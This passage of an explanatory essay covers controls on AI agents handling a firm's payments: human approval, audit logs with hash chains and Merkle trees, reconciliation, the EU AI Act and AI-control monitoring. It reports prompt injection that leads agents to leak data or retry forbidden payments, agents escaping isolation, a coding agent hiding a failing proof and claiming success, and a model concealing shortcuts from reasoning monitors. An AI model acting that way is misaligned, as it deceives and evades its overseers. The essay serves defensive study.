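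The bank required one employee to enter such a transaction, a second to check it and a third, more senior employee to approve it. Its loan software made staff enter this interest payment as if they were repaying the whole loan, and then divert the principal to an internal "wash" account. According to the manual, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields to do this. The first employee filled in only the field labelled "principal". All three employees believed this was enough, and the approver replied by e-mail, "Principal is going to wash." The software then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it gave no amount, and the staff expected the interest to leave anyway.

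Binding the approval to a digest wouldn't have helped, because the bank carried out exactly the transaction that its staff had approved. They saw the real entries and could have refused, but they misunderstood what the entries would do. All three had the same false belief, and a fourth approver who shared it wouldn't have caught the mistake. A screen that showed the total about to leave the bank might well have exposed it, because anyone expecting $7.8 million would notice $900 million. This is a reason to show people who approve an agent's requests the effects, as computed by trusted software, as well as the inputs.

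The mistake was also hard to undo. Some lenders kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could. An appeals court overturned his ruling in September 2022, two years after the transfer. According to Law360's *2nd circ gives citi win in 500m revlon wire transfer fight* (2022), the court ruled for Citi because the loan wasn't yet due and the payment was unusual enough that the lenders should have suspected a mistake.

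### Experiments with people as checkers

People who work with an automated system tend to rely on its output instead of looking for evidence themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Adding a second person doesn't necessarily correct for it. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the automated aid had failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions.

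*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better information helps people judge an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, and nothing in the request itself looks wrong. Chen and colleagues likewise criticize approval prompts in general for rarely including the history that the approver needs.

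Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four interfaces. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
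| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing the exact action helped, but people also needed the original instruction and the history. The benefit of organising the facts is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two rows is a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best interface, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They will probably miss a larger share at work, where unsafe requests are much rarer and people aren't expecting them.

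*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment, which Anthropic ran while deciding whether to replace most permission prompts in its programming agent with an automatic check. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

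The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their approvals. They had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless. Some of the decline may reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Anthropic published the result in support of its own product. Still, a careful approver would have to do much better than these testers to be a dependable second party.

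The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. It is a useful filter, but it is itself a language model and may make the same mistakes as the agent. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic advised against using the check in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. The check doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. A firm could protect its human approvers in the same way by withholding the explanations from them.

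### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts; its earlier article gave 93%. Approval rates this high are expected if most requests are harmless. They are often taken as evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing many of them, but they don't establish it on their own. Suppose two requests in every 1,000 are dangerous and users refuse 30. The approval rate is 97% whether those 30 include both of the dangerous requests or neither. Finding out whether users catch dangerous requests requires planting some and counting how many users approve, as in the experiment with the testers.

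The rate also excludes actions that users were never asked to approve. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. An agent that turned a tired user's approvals into a standing permission would continue to act on them without asking again.

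*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the first tenth to the last, the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code.

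The reviewers' approving more code with fewer comments fits both habituation and justified trust. All four main agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the code improved. If it did, the reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. The reviewers who became more lenient also cut their comments most, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of habituation, but better code would also need fewer comments.

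### Asking less often

If people stop reading after dozens of requests, a firm could ask them only about the few that matter. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted a different design, but it suggests that the user read it. A firm that makes fewer requests needn't save them all for the end of a task. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They confirmed the agents' work either at chosen points along the way or only at the end. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

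Integrity labels can reduce the number of approvals further, because the software has to request approval only for actions that fail its policy. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that agents needed across all the AgentDojo tasks they completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that requested approval before every consequential action needed 48.2 on average. Simple labels reduced this to 32.4 and FIDES to 18.8. Prudentia, whose planner takes the policies into account, needed about 17. With o4-mini, Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was larger (19.2 approvals compared with 36.8), but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

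No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve the legitimate requests and stop the attacks, so they measured how much less often the agent requests approval, not whether people respond to the requests more accurately. They also point out that labels can replace approval only as a defence against attacks, because the planner's own mistakes can pass the label checks without anyone being asked to approve the action.

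Fewer approval requests can come with worse protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no professional software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead in that group, compared with about 40% in the group asked about each action.

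Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the action came up. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked. The two designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show why people who saw fewer prompts approved more of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them up.

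A hostile agent can also improve its chances of getting an approval by sending more requests. Suppose a careful cashier approves 5% of false payments, and the agent submits 20 different ones. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Kodathala and colleagues therefore want the software to limit how many requests an agent can make, merge duplicates and lock the agent out after repeated refusals.

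For the firm with the chairs, the gate could pay invoices that match an order, an arrival record and an account already in the supplier register, and send only payments to new accounts to the cashier for approval. If two of the month's 200 payments involve a new account, the cashier has time to phone both suppliers on the numbers already on file, not the ones in the e-mails. The call gives the cashier evidence that doesn't come from the agent. The other 198 payments depend entirely on the gate and the records it checks, and an adversary who knows this will try to make a false payment look like one of them.

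## Audit logs and reconciliation with the world

If one of those 198 payments is false, the firm has to discover it afterwards and trace how it happened. Rule C4 makes tracing possible by requiring a protected, append-only log of every operation. For the payment to the chair supplier, the log must record at least the time, the agent that proposed the payment, the procedure and its arguments, the records that the gate compared, any approval, and the cash balance before and after.

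Agents' logs often lack information that an audit needs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how researchers replayed the logs of past agent runs through a program that checks whether events happened in the required order, such as approval before payment. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky kinds of action. It caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

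### Hash chains

Erasing ink leaves a trace, but anyone who can write to a computer file can change an entry without leaving one. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The logging program computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash. For entry eᵢ,

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

A toy hash function shows how this works. Each entry's hash is the remainder when 7 times the previous hash, plus the entry's amount, is divided by 97. The chain starts from 0.

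| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Hash | Hash if entry 2 becomes $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invoice from the chair supplier | $2,000 | 7 × 0 + 2,000 = 2,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 2. Payment to the chair supplier | $2,000 | 7 × 60 + 2,000 = 2,420 | 92 | 62 |
| 3. Payment to the printer | $500 | 7 × 92 + 500 = 1,144 | 77 | 61 |

Suppose an auditor writes down the last hash, 77. The chain would end in 61 if somebody later changed entry 2 to $1,000, in 47 if they deleted it, and in 1 if they swapped it with entry 3. With the toy function, a forger can easily find a change that keeps the same hash, since $2,097 leaves the same remainder as $2,000. Shah and Kathrotia use SHA-256, a standard function with a 32-byte result, for which nobody knows a feasible way to do this.

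The chain protects little without the auditor's note. A thief who can rewrite the whole file can change entry 2, recompute the later hashes as 62 and 61, and leave an internally consistent chain. The thief can also delete entry 3, because the first two entries form a valid chain that ends in 92. The firm therefore has to keep recent hashes where nobody who can edit the log can change them, for example with an outside auditor. Digital signatures help only if the thief doesn't control the signing key.

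### Merkle trees

To check that an early entry belongs to a chain of a million, an auditor has to recompute nearly a million hashes. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker by hashing the entries in pairs. For a log with entries a, b, c and d:

1. Hash each entry to get A, B, C and D.
2. Hash the pairs to get P = H(A, B) and Q = H(C, D).
3. Hash those two to get the root, R = H(P, Q).

The auditor keeps only R. To prove that c is in the log, the firm supplies c and a witness, which consists of the hashes D and P. The checker is a calculation in which the auditor computes C from c, then Q from C and D, then the root from P and Q, and compares the result with R.

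Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. For a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰), the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With these hashes, the firm can prove to a supplier that the log contains a particular payment without revealing the other entries.

Shah and Kathrotia's Agent Flight Recorder chains an agent's actions, groups them into Merkle trees and can publish the roots on a public ledger. In tests on synthetic workloads, it detected edits, deletions, reordering and forks (where a log splits into two conflicting versions). Logging added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

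Neither structure can reveal an event that nobody recorded. If a program sends $2,000 without writing an entry, the chain has no gap. The log's completeness depends on how the firm controls access to its bank. If only one program has the bank password, and that program writes to the log before it sends money, every payment has an entry. A crash between the two steps leaves an entry without a payment, which is easier to investigate than an unrecorded payment. Shah and Kathrotia leave two attacks on completeness unsolved. An attacker can steer an agent onto a channel that the software doesn't log, or flood the log with events.

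### A theorem about logs, and a log that lost a third of its records

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives a proof of completeness for one design. Agents propose changes to a program called the meta-agent, which tests each proposal against written invariants and is the only component that can change the shared records. Write Lⱼ for the log after step j. If the next step is a decision by the meta-agent, then

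Lⱼ₊₁ = Lⱼ followed by exactly one new entry,

and otherwise Lⱼ₊₁ = Lⱼ. An approval entry contains the action and the time. A refusal entry also names the invariant that the proposal would have broken. In an extended version, a human supervisor may override the invariants, and the log then lists which ones the supervisor's change satisfied, so an auditor can find every override.

Sterling calls the theorem "purely structural". It covers which steps write to the log and what the entries look like, but not whether the decisions were right. If the invariants omit sales tax, the log will correctly record the meta-agent approving a $2,695 order as if it cost $2,450. Sterling also leaves it to the surrounding software to record outside information correctly, so a false delivery note would be logged in the same way as a true one.

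The proof treats the system as taking one step at a time. Jing tested several programs writing to the same log file at once, and 9.66% of the records disappeared with two writers, 21.93% with four, and 31.32% with eight. Some surviving lines were broken, and the program that read the log skipped them without reporting them. The same system had logged every step when its test cases ran one after another, so an ordinary test would have missed the fault.

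Jing fixed the fault by making each program lock the file before writing and confirm that the entry had reached the disk. After that, no records were lost with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A hash chain wouldn't necessarily have exposed the fault. If each writer continues from the last entry that survived, the chain is valid but omits the lost entries. A firm can detect the missing entries by comparing the log with another count, such as the number of payments on the bank's statement.

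### The harness's record and the model's account

After an agent pays the chair supplier, an engineer may find three texts that people call its log. The harness recorded a call to "pay invoice" with supplier 118 and $2,000 as arguments. The model wrote a report to the manager saying that it had checked the order and paid the supplier. The model may also have written out its reasoning before acting.

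Only the harness's record is evidence independent of the model. The model writes both the report and the reasoning, and a mistaken or hostile model can write false ones. In Philipp's example, a coding agent silenced a failing proof and then announced success. The firm can store the report and the reasoning in a hash chain, but this would prove only that the model wrote them, not that they are true. The reasoning may still help an investigator, and some developers monitor it for signs of harmful intent, which the next section discusses.

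Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the harness write every record and store it where the agent can't modify it. The harness also has to avoid copying claims from the text it handles. In the study of replayed logs, an attacker who planted one line naming a false source in a tool's output could defeat a simple check on where data came from. This worked in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers closed this gap by identifying each result by the tool call that produced it, regardless of what the text contained.

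### Recording what reached the model

A list of tool calls shows what an agent did, but often not why. One agent started deleting Summer Yue's e-mails, apparently after the software dropped her instruction while condensing the inbox. A list of its tool calls would show the deletions but not the lost instruction. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which programs that condense an agent's context kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average.

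They therefore propose a record at each of eight points where the harness moves information. Five concern what the model receives or remembers: receiving tool results, assembling the context, condensing information, writing to long-term memory, and merging memories. The other three are taking actions, rolling them back, and delegating work to another agent. Each record contains hashes and integrity labels for the inputs and outputs, along with the checks the harness ran. An investigator can then start from a false payment and follow the account number back through the agent's memory to the e-mail that supplied it.

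Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with planted faults, such as a reused approval or a memory that had lost its source label.

| What the software recorded | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard tracing of the agent's steps | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| All eight points, fixed rules only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
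| All eight points, fixed rules and model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The fixed rules missed only cases in which the software had reworded a user's instruction and lost part of its meaning. Detecting those cases requires a second model, which an attacker can try to influence. To limit this danger, Shah and Kathrotia suggest extracting the user's constraints before any untrusted text enters the context, and having a fixed rule block any summary that the second model flags as missing a constraint.

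The faults came from six families that the records were designed to expose, so the test doesn't show how many unforeseen faults the records would reveal. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the links between each piece of text and its sources, they could trace only 48.3% of the faulty runs to the right step. The fixed checks took a median of less than a tenth of a millisecond, and a record averaged 524 bytes, much less than full transcripts and screenshots need.

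### Counting the chairs

The log for the fictitious supplier would show no errors, because every step went through a certified procedure. To discover the fraud, the firm has to compare its records with evidence from outside them, which accountants call reconciliation. In Clark and Wilson's terms, reconciliation is the part of an integrity verification procedure (IVP) that tests external consistency.

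A stock count catches this fraud, but checking the bank statement doesn't, because the statement and the ledger both show $2,000 leaving the firm's account. The firm could also ask the supplier in writing to confirm the purchase. But if it uses the address in the supplier register, the letter goes to the thief, who will confirm the purchase. The firm has to find the address independently, for example in a public register of companies, where it may discover that the supplier doesn't exist.

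The bank statement and the supplier's confirmation catch other frauds. If an agent pays someone without going through the logging program, the bank statement will show a payment that isn't in the log. If an agent diverts a real supplier's $2,000 payment for chairs to another account, the chairs will be in the storeroom and the amounts on the statement will match the ledger, but the supplier will reply that the firm still owes it the money.

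These checks work only if the evidence reaches the checker without passing through the agent. A separate program should fetch the statement directly from the bank, because an agent that downloads it could change a line. The person who counts the chairs should write down the count before seeing the recorded number, since someone who expects 40 chairs may write 40 without counting carefully.

Reconciliation and the log also depend on each other. If the firm counts 38 chairs, it can't tell from the count alone whether the supplier delivered too few, someone took two home or an agent recorded the arrival wrongly. The log shows who recorded each arrival and removal since the last count, so the firm knows where to start asking. Some purchases leave nothing to count. If the fictitious supplier had invoiced for cleaning, the firm would need someone who works in the building and has no part in the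 payment to confirm that the cleaning was done.

### What delay costs

A count finds a fraud only after the money has gone. Suppose a false line in the stock record grows by $2,000 a month. The firm counts every T months, each count has probability d of including that line, and the fraud starts at a random time between counts. The average wait before discovery is

T(1/d − ½).

With a full count once a year, T is 12 and d is 1, so the wait averages six months and the loss $12,000. If the firm instead counts a randomly chosen tenth of its stock every month, T is 1 and d is 0.1. The average wait rises to 9.5 months and the loss to $19,000, even though the firm counts slightly more stock over the year. Counting the storeroom in a fixed order, a tenth each month, would reduce the average wait to five months. But a thief who knows the order can put the false chairs in the part that the firm has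 just counted, and then has nearly ten months before the firm counts that part again.

A model can make the loss grow much faster, because it doesn't need a month between false invoices. The firm could lose all its cash in one morning, before anyone could count the stock. The gate therefore has to limit the loss until the next count. With a limit of $4,000 a month on unsigned orders, an agent can steal at most $48,000 through such orders between full yearly counts, and $4,000 between full monthly ones. A program can easily check the bank statement every day, but a stock count takes people's time, so a firm that can't count often needs a lower limit.

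### Logging and oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require logs and human oversight for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the areas covered. The Act's definition would probably include the recruiter's system that scores CVs but not a model that records invoices.

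These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include those areas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

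The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must at least record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. This minimum is close to what C4 would require. The article doesn't mention hash chains or any other protection against later changes.

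*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many failures come from confusion about roles, delegation and oversight. Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment illustrates the point, although no AI was involved. A log of system events would show three people handling the transaction correctly, but not that all three misunderstood the "principal" field.

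The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch, so a firm could give them all these abilities and still have them approve most dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did. The article also requires separation of duty for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, so a second model can't replace either of them. National or EU lawmakers may waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

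An organisation that uses a high-risk system also has duties under *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep their logs under the rules for their sector. Six months is short for a firm that counts its stock once a year. If a December count finds that 40 chairs recorded in January don't exist, a firm that kept its agents' logs for only six months can't look up which agent recorded their arrival.

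## How this differs from monitoring a model for harmful behaviour

AI developers also read their agents' logs to check for harmful behaviour, in a ledger or anywhere else. This is part of AI control, an approach that limits the damage a model can do if it acts against its operator, by monitoring its actions, reviewing the risky ones and restricting its access. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, treat such measures as a second line of defence, which can reduce harm even if training has failed to give a model the intended aims.

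Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that DeepMind plans as if a powerful agent might actively try to evade oversight. A gate is also designed for that possibility, but handles it differently from monitoring.

| | Integrity rules | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| What they protect | Named records, such as the ledger | Anything the agent's behaviour might harm |
| What they promise | The records stay valid for every possible output | Monitoring catches some share of harmful actions |
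| What the firm must trust | The gate, the software beneath it, and the people who wrote and certified the conditions | The monitor, its access to the agent's actions, the limits on the agent, and the people who respond to alarms |
| If a valid action is harmful | The gate accepts it | The monitor may flag it |
| If nobody can define "valid" | Nobody can write the gate | The monitor can still give a verdict, but its error rate is hard to measure |

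### A property and a rate

*Securing the Future of AI Agents* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes AI "supervisors" that review an agent's reasoning, actions and plans, and can block an action before it does damage. DeepMind tracks three figures: coverage (the share of traffic the supervisors monitor), recall (the share of misaligned behaviour they catch) and time to response.

Coverage multiplied by recall gives the share of all misbehaviour that the monitor finds, provided misbehaviour is no more common in unmonitored traffic than in the rest. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, describes a monitor that runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and covers about 99.9% of one developer's internal coding traffic. If its recall were 90%, it would find about 89.9% of the misbehaviour, and nearly all the misses would be in sessions it had reviewed. Recall is also harder to measure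 than coverage, because the developer has to know about the cases the monitor missed. Planting known cases helps only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

That monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes after it ends. This may be soon enough for code waiting to be merged, but a bank transfer may already have gone through. A gate acts before the transfer, and recall does not apply to it because its guarantee covers every possible output.

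Still, an imperfect monitor can prevent a lot of harm, especially from an agent that misbehaves repeatedly. Suppose the monitor blocks each false payment with probability q, independently of the others, and the firm suspends the agent at the first alarm. The average number of false payments that get through before then is

(1 − q)/q.

With q = 0.8 and payments of $2,000, this is a quarter of a payment, or $500. The calculation depends heavily on independence. If the monitor always misses one kind of false payment, an agent that makes only that kind never sets off an alarm, and the monitor doesn't limit the loss.

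False alarms also take up people's time. Suppose ten of 10,000 payments are false, and the monitor catches nine of them but also flags 2% of the honest payments. It raises about 209 alarms, of which only one in 23 is real. The people who investigate them may well start dismissing alarms without reading them.

### Trusting the monitor

Nobody can certify a language model as a gate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this partly to the lack of a formal specification of which actions to allow after each possible history. A monitor doesn't need such a specification if it is only expected to meet a detection rate. But the firm has to trust that the rate measured on past traffic still holds and that somebody will respond to an alarm in time. If the monitor and the agent are similar models, they may also make the same mistakes.

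Both approaches need access restrictions that work. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents at OpenAI were able to escape their isolation and compromise systems at Hugging Face because the isolation was incomplete. A shared service could make internet requests that the agents themselves could not. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) instead emphasises monitoring, and writes that by OpenAI's admission, better monitoring might have prevented the incident. These explanations are compatible, because a firm can put gates only on the routes to its records that it knows about, and monitoring gives it some chance of noticing that an agent has found another.

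### Work without a definition of "valid"

A gate accepts any entry that satisfies its rules, even if the entry is wrong. If the agent orders 200 chairs for a firm of 12 people, in batches that each satisfy the rules, the gate accepts every batch. A monitor may still flag the orders, even though no rule mentions the number of staff.

Somebody could add that rule, but other instructions are harder to turn into conditions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the examples "do not share sensitive data" and "do not take harmful actions". What counts as sensitive or harmful depends on context in ways that formal policy languages can't express. The paper proposes translating such instructions into formal policies automatically, and defines a translation as correct when the policy allows the same actions as the instruction in every state the system can reach.

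Suppose a manager's instruction not to buy more furniture than the firm needs is translated into a policy that allows 50 chairs a year. The policy may match the instruction for years, but if the firm opens a second office and needs more chairs, the policy will block purchases that the instruction would allow. The paper acknowledges that nobody can check directly whether a policy matches an instruction, because ordinary language is ambiguous, and that any automatic check can only be probabilistic.

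The case for monitoring is strongest when a task has no written test of a valid result. This is true of much of the work that firms want agents to do, such as summarising a lease or negotiating with a supplier. During a negotiation, integrity rules can protect the ledger and limit whom the agent may e-mail, but they don't check whether the agent is conceding too much. A monitor can at least read the messages and flag a strange concession.

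However, the missing definition also makes monitoring hard to evaluate. To measure recall, somebody has to label past sessions as harmful or harmless, and people will disagree about the borderline ones. The harder it is to define harm for a task, the less a measured detection rate means. A firm may still prefer monitoring with a roughly known detection rate to no check at all.

### Written reasoning as evidence

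Monitors often read a model's written reasoning in the hope of spotting a harmful plan before the model acts on it. In October 2026 Google published evidence on how reliable this is. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended) to a model's written reasoning.

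*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small run that applied a penalty to the model's reasoning and was not part of any production model. During the run, the number of shortcut-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

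Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning alone would have concluded that it was taking fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues more generally that training which penalises only detected violations can favour undetected ones. Dragan and Popa use the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon itself didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

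Google's figures allow a rough estimate of how much reassurance clean reasoning provides. Suppose a tenth of a model's entries involve a shortcut, and honest entries never come with reasoning that mentions one. Write s for the share of shortcuts that go unmentioned. Among the entries with clean reasoning, the share that involve a shortcut is

0.1s / (0.1s + 0.9).

This is 1.2% for Google's starting figure and 3.9% for its final one. Clean reasoning still lowers the suspicion from 10%, but by less than before. If a hostile model never mentions what it is doing, s is 1 and the suspicion stays at 10%. The firm cannot know s for such a model.

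Reasoning that mentions a shortcut is much better evidence than reasoning that mentions none. Even at the end of Google's run, the model's reasoning mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so a firm can use the reasoning to raise an alarm. But the reasoning is an unconstrained data item, like everything else the model writes, so the firm shouldn't accept an entry because the reasoning looks honest.

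The value of written reasoning as evidence can also change from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that written reasoning can be unfaithful. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually able to control what its reasoning contains, and that this went unnoticed at its release because the relevant test didn't exist yet. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning. Marcus fears that such techniques could make monitoring difficult or impossible. They don't affect a gate, which checks only the proposed entry.

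### The model as an insider

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, makes a case for combining the two approaches. He argues that companies should treat models as insider risks, without assuming they are malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised.

Nadella concludes that controls on what a model can access and do must sit outside the model. He considers readable reasoning "non-negotiable" but "not sufficient or dependable". He recommends having models test and verify one another, but warns that one opaque model monitoring another inside opaque software amounts to "nested black boxes".

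Some of the seven principles in Neely's *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (2026) closely resemble the Clark-Wilson rules. Every meaningful action must leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read, as with the log in rule C4, and the organisation must be able to set a model's permissions independently, as with the lists in rule E2. Neely compares this to a bank that employs a brilliant analyst but doesn't let the analyst sign for the treasury account. Other principles are closer to AI control. Companies should assume from the start that a model is compromised, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. For record-keeping, this works best if the agent is editing a staged copy, because stopping it then can't leave the ledger half-changed.

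The comparison with employees suits these rules because Clark and Wilson designed them for clerks with legitimate access. It fits less well where a firm relies on deterrence. A clerk who steals risks dismissal and prison, which probably deters some thefts that the firm's controls would miss. A firm can't count on the same deterrent with a model, so its controls have to be stronger.

Nadella's principles also don't specify what makes a record correct. A company could give every model its own permissions, log all its actions and be able to stop it, and still pay for chairs that never arrived. It also needs a gate that checks payments against deliveries.

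### An invoice that passes through both

The firm with the chairs can combine a gate and a monitor without weakening the gate. The model proposes an entry, and the gate checks it against the firm's records. If the gate accepts the entry, the monitor reviews it along with the agent's recent history and can hold it for the manager. The monitor can't post entries or overrule the gate's refusals.

Write A for the set of entries that the gate accepts and B for the set that the monitor lets through. The ledger then receives only entries in

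A ∩ B,

the set of entries that are in both. Every one of them is in A, so the records stay valid even if the monitor is wrong about everything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general point that narrowing the set of permitted actions preserves everything a policy already excluded. If the monitor could overrule the gate, the ledger would also receive entries that only the monitor had accepted, and the guarantee would be lost. The manager may release an entry that the monitor has held, because that entry has already passed the gate.

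If the model misreads the amount on an invoice, the gate rejects the entry whether or not the monitor detects the error. But the gate accepts an order for 40 chairs from the most expensive of three approved suppliers. The monitor may detect that the model changed its choice just after reading that supplier's brochure, and hold the order until the manager has compared the quotes. If the monitor misses this, the gate still limits the overpayment to $440.

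The monitor can also use the gate's refusals. Suppose a hidden line in an e-mail leads the agent to propose a payment to an unknown account 30 times, changing the request slightly after each refusal. The gate blocks every attempt, so the ledger is unharmed. But honest work would rarely produce so many refused requests of this kind, so the monitor can suspend the agent before it tries something that the gate's conditions don't cover.

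A false arrival record from the storeroom clerk can get past both the monitor and the gate. The agent has done nothing wrong, so its behaviour is normal, and the monitor has no more information about the storeroom than the gate does. The firm still has to send someone to count the chairs to find out whether the record is true.
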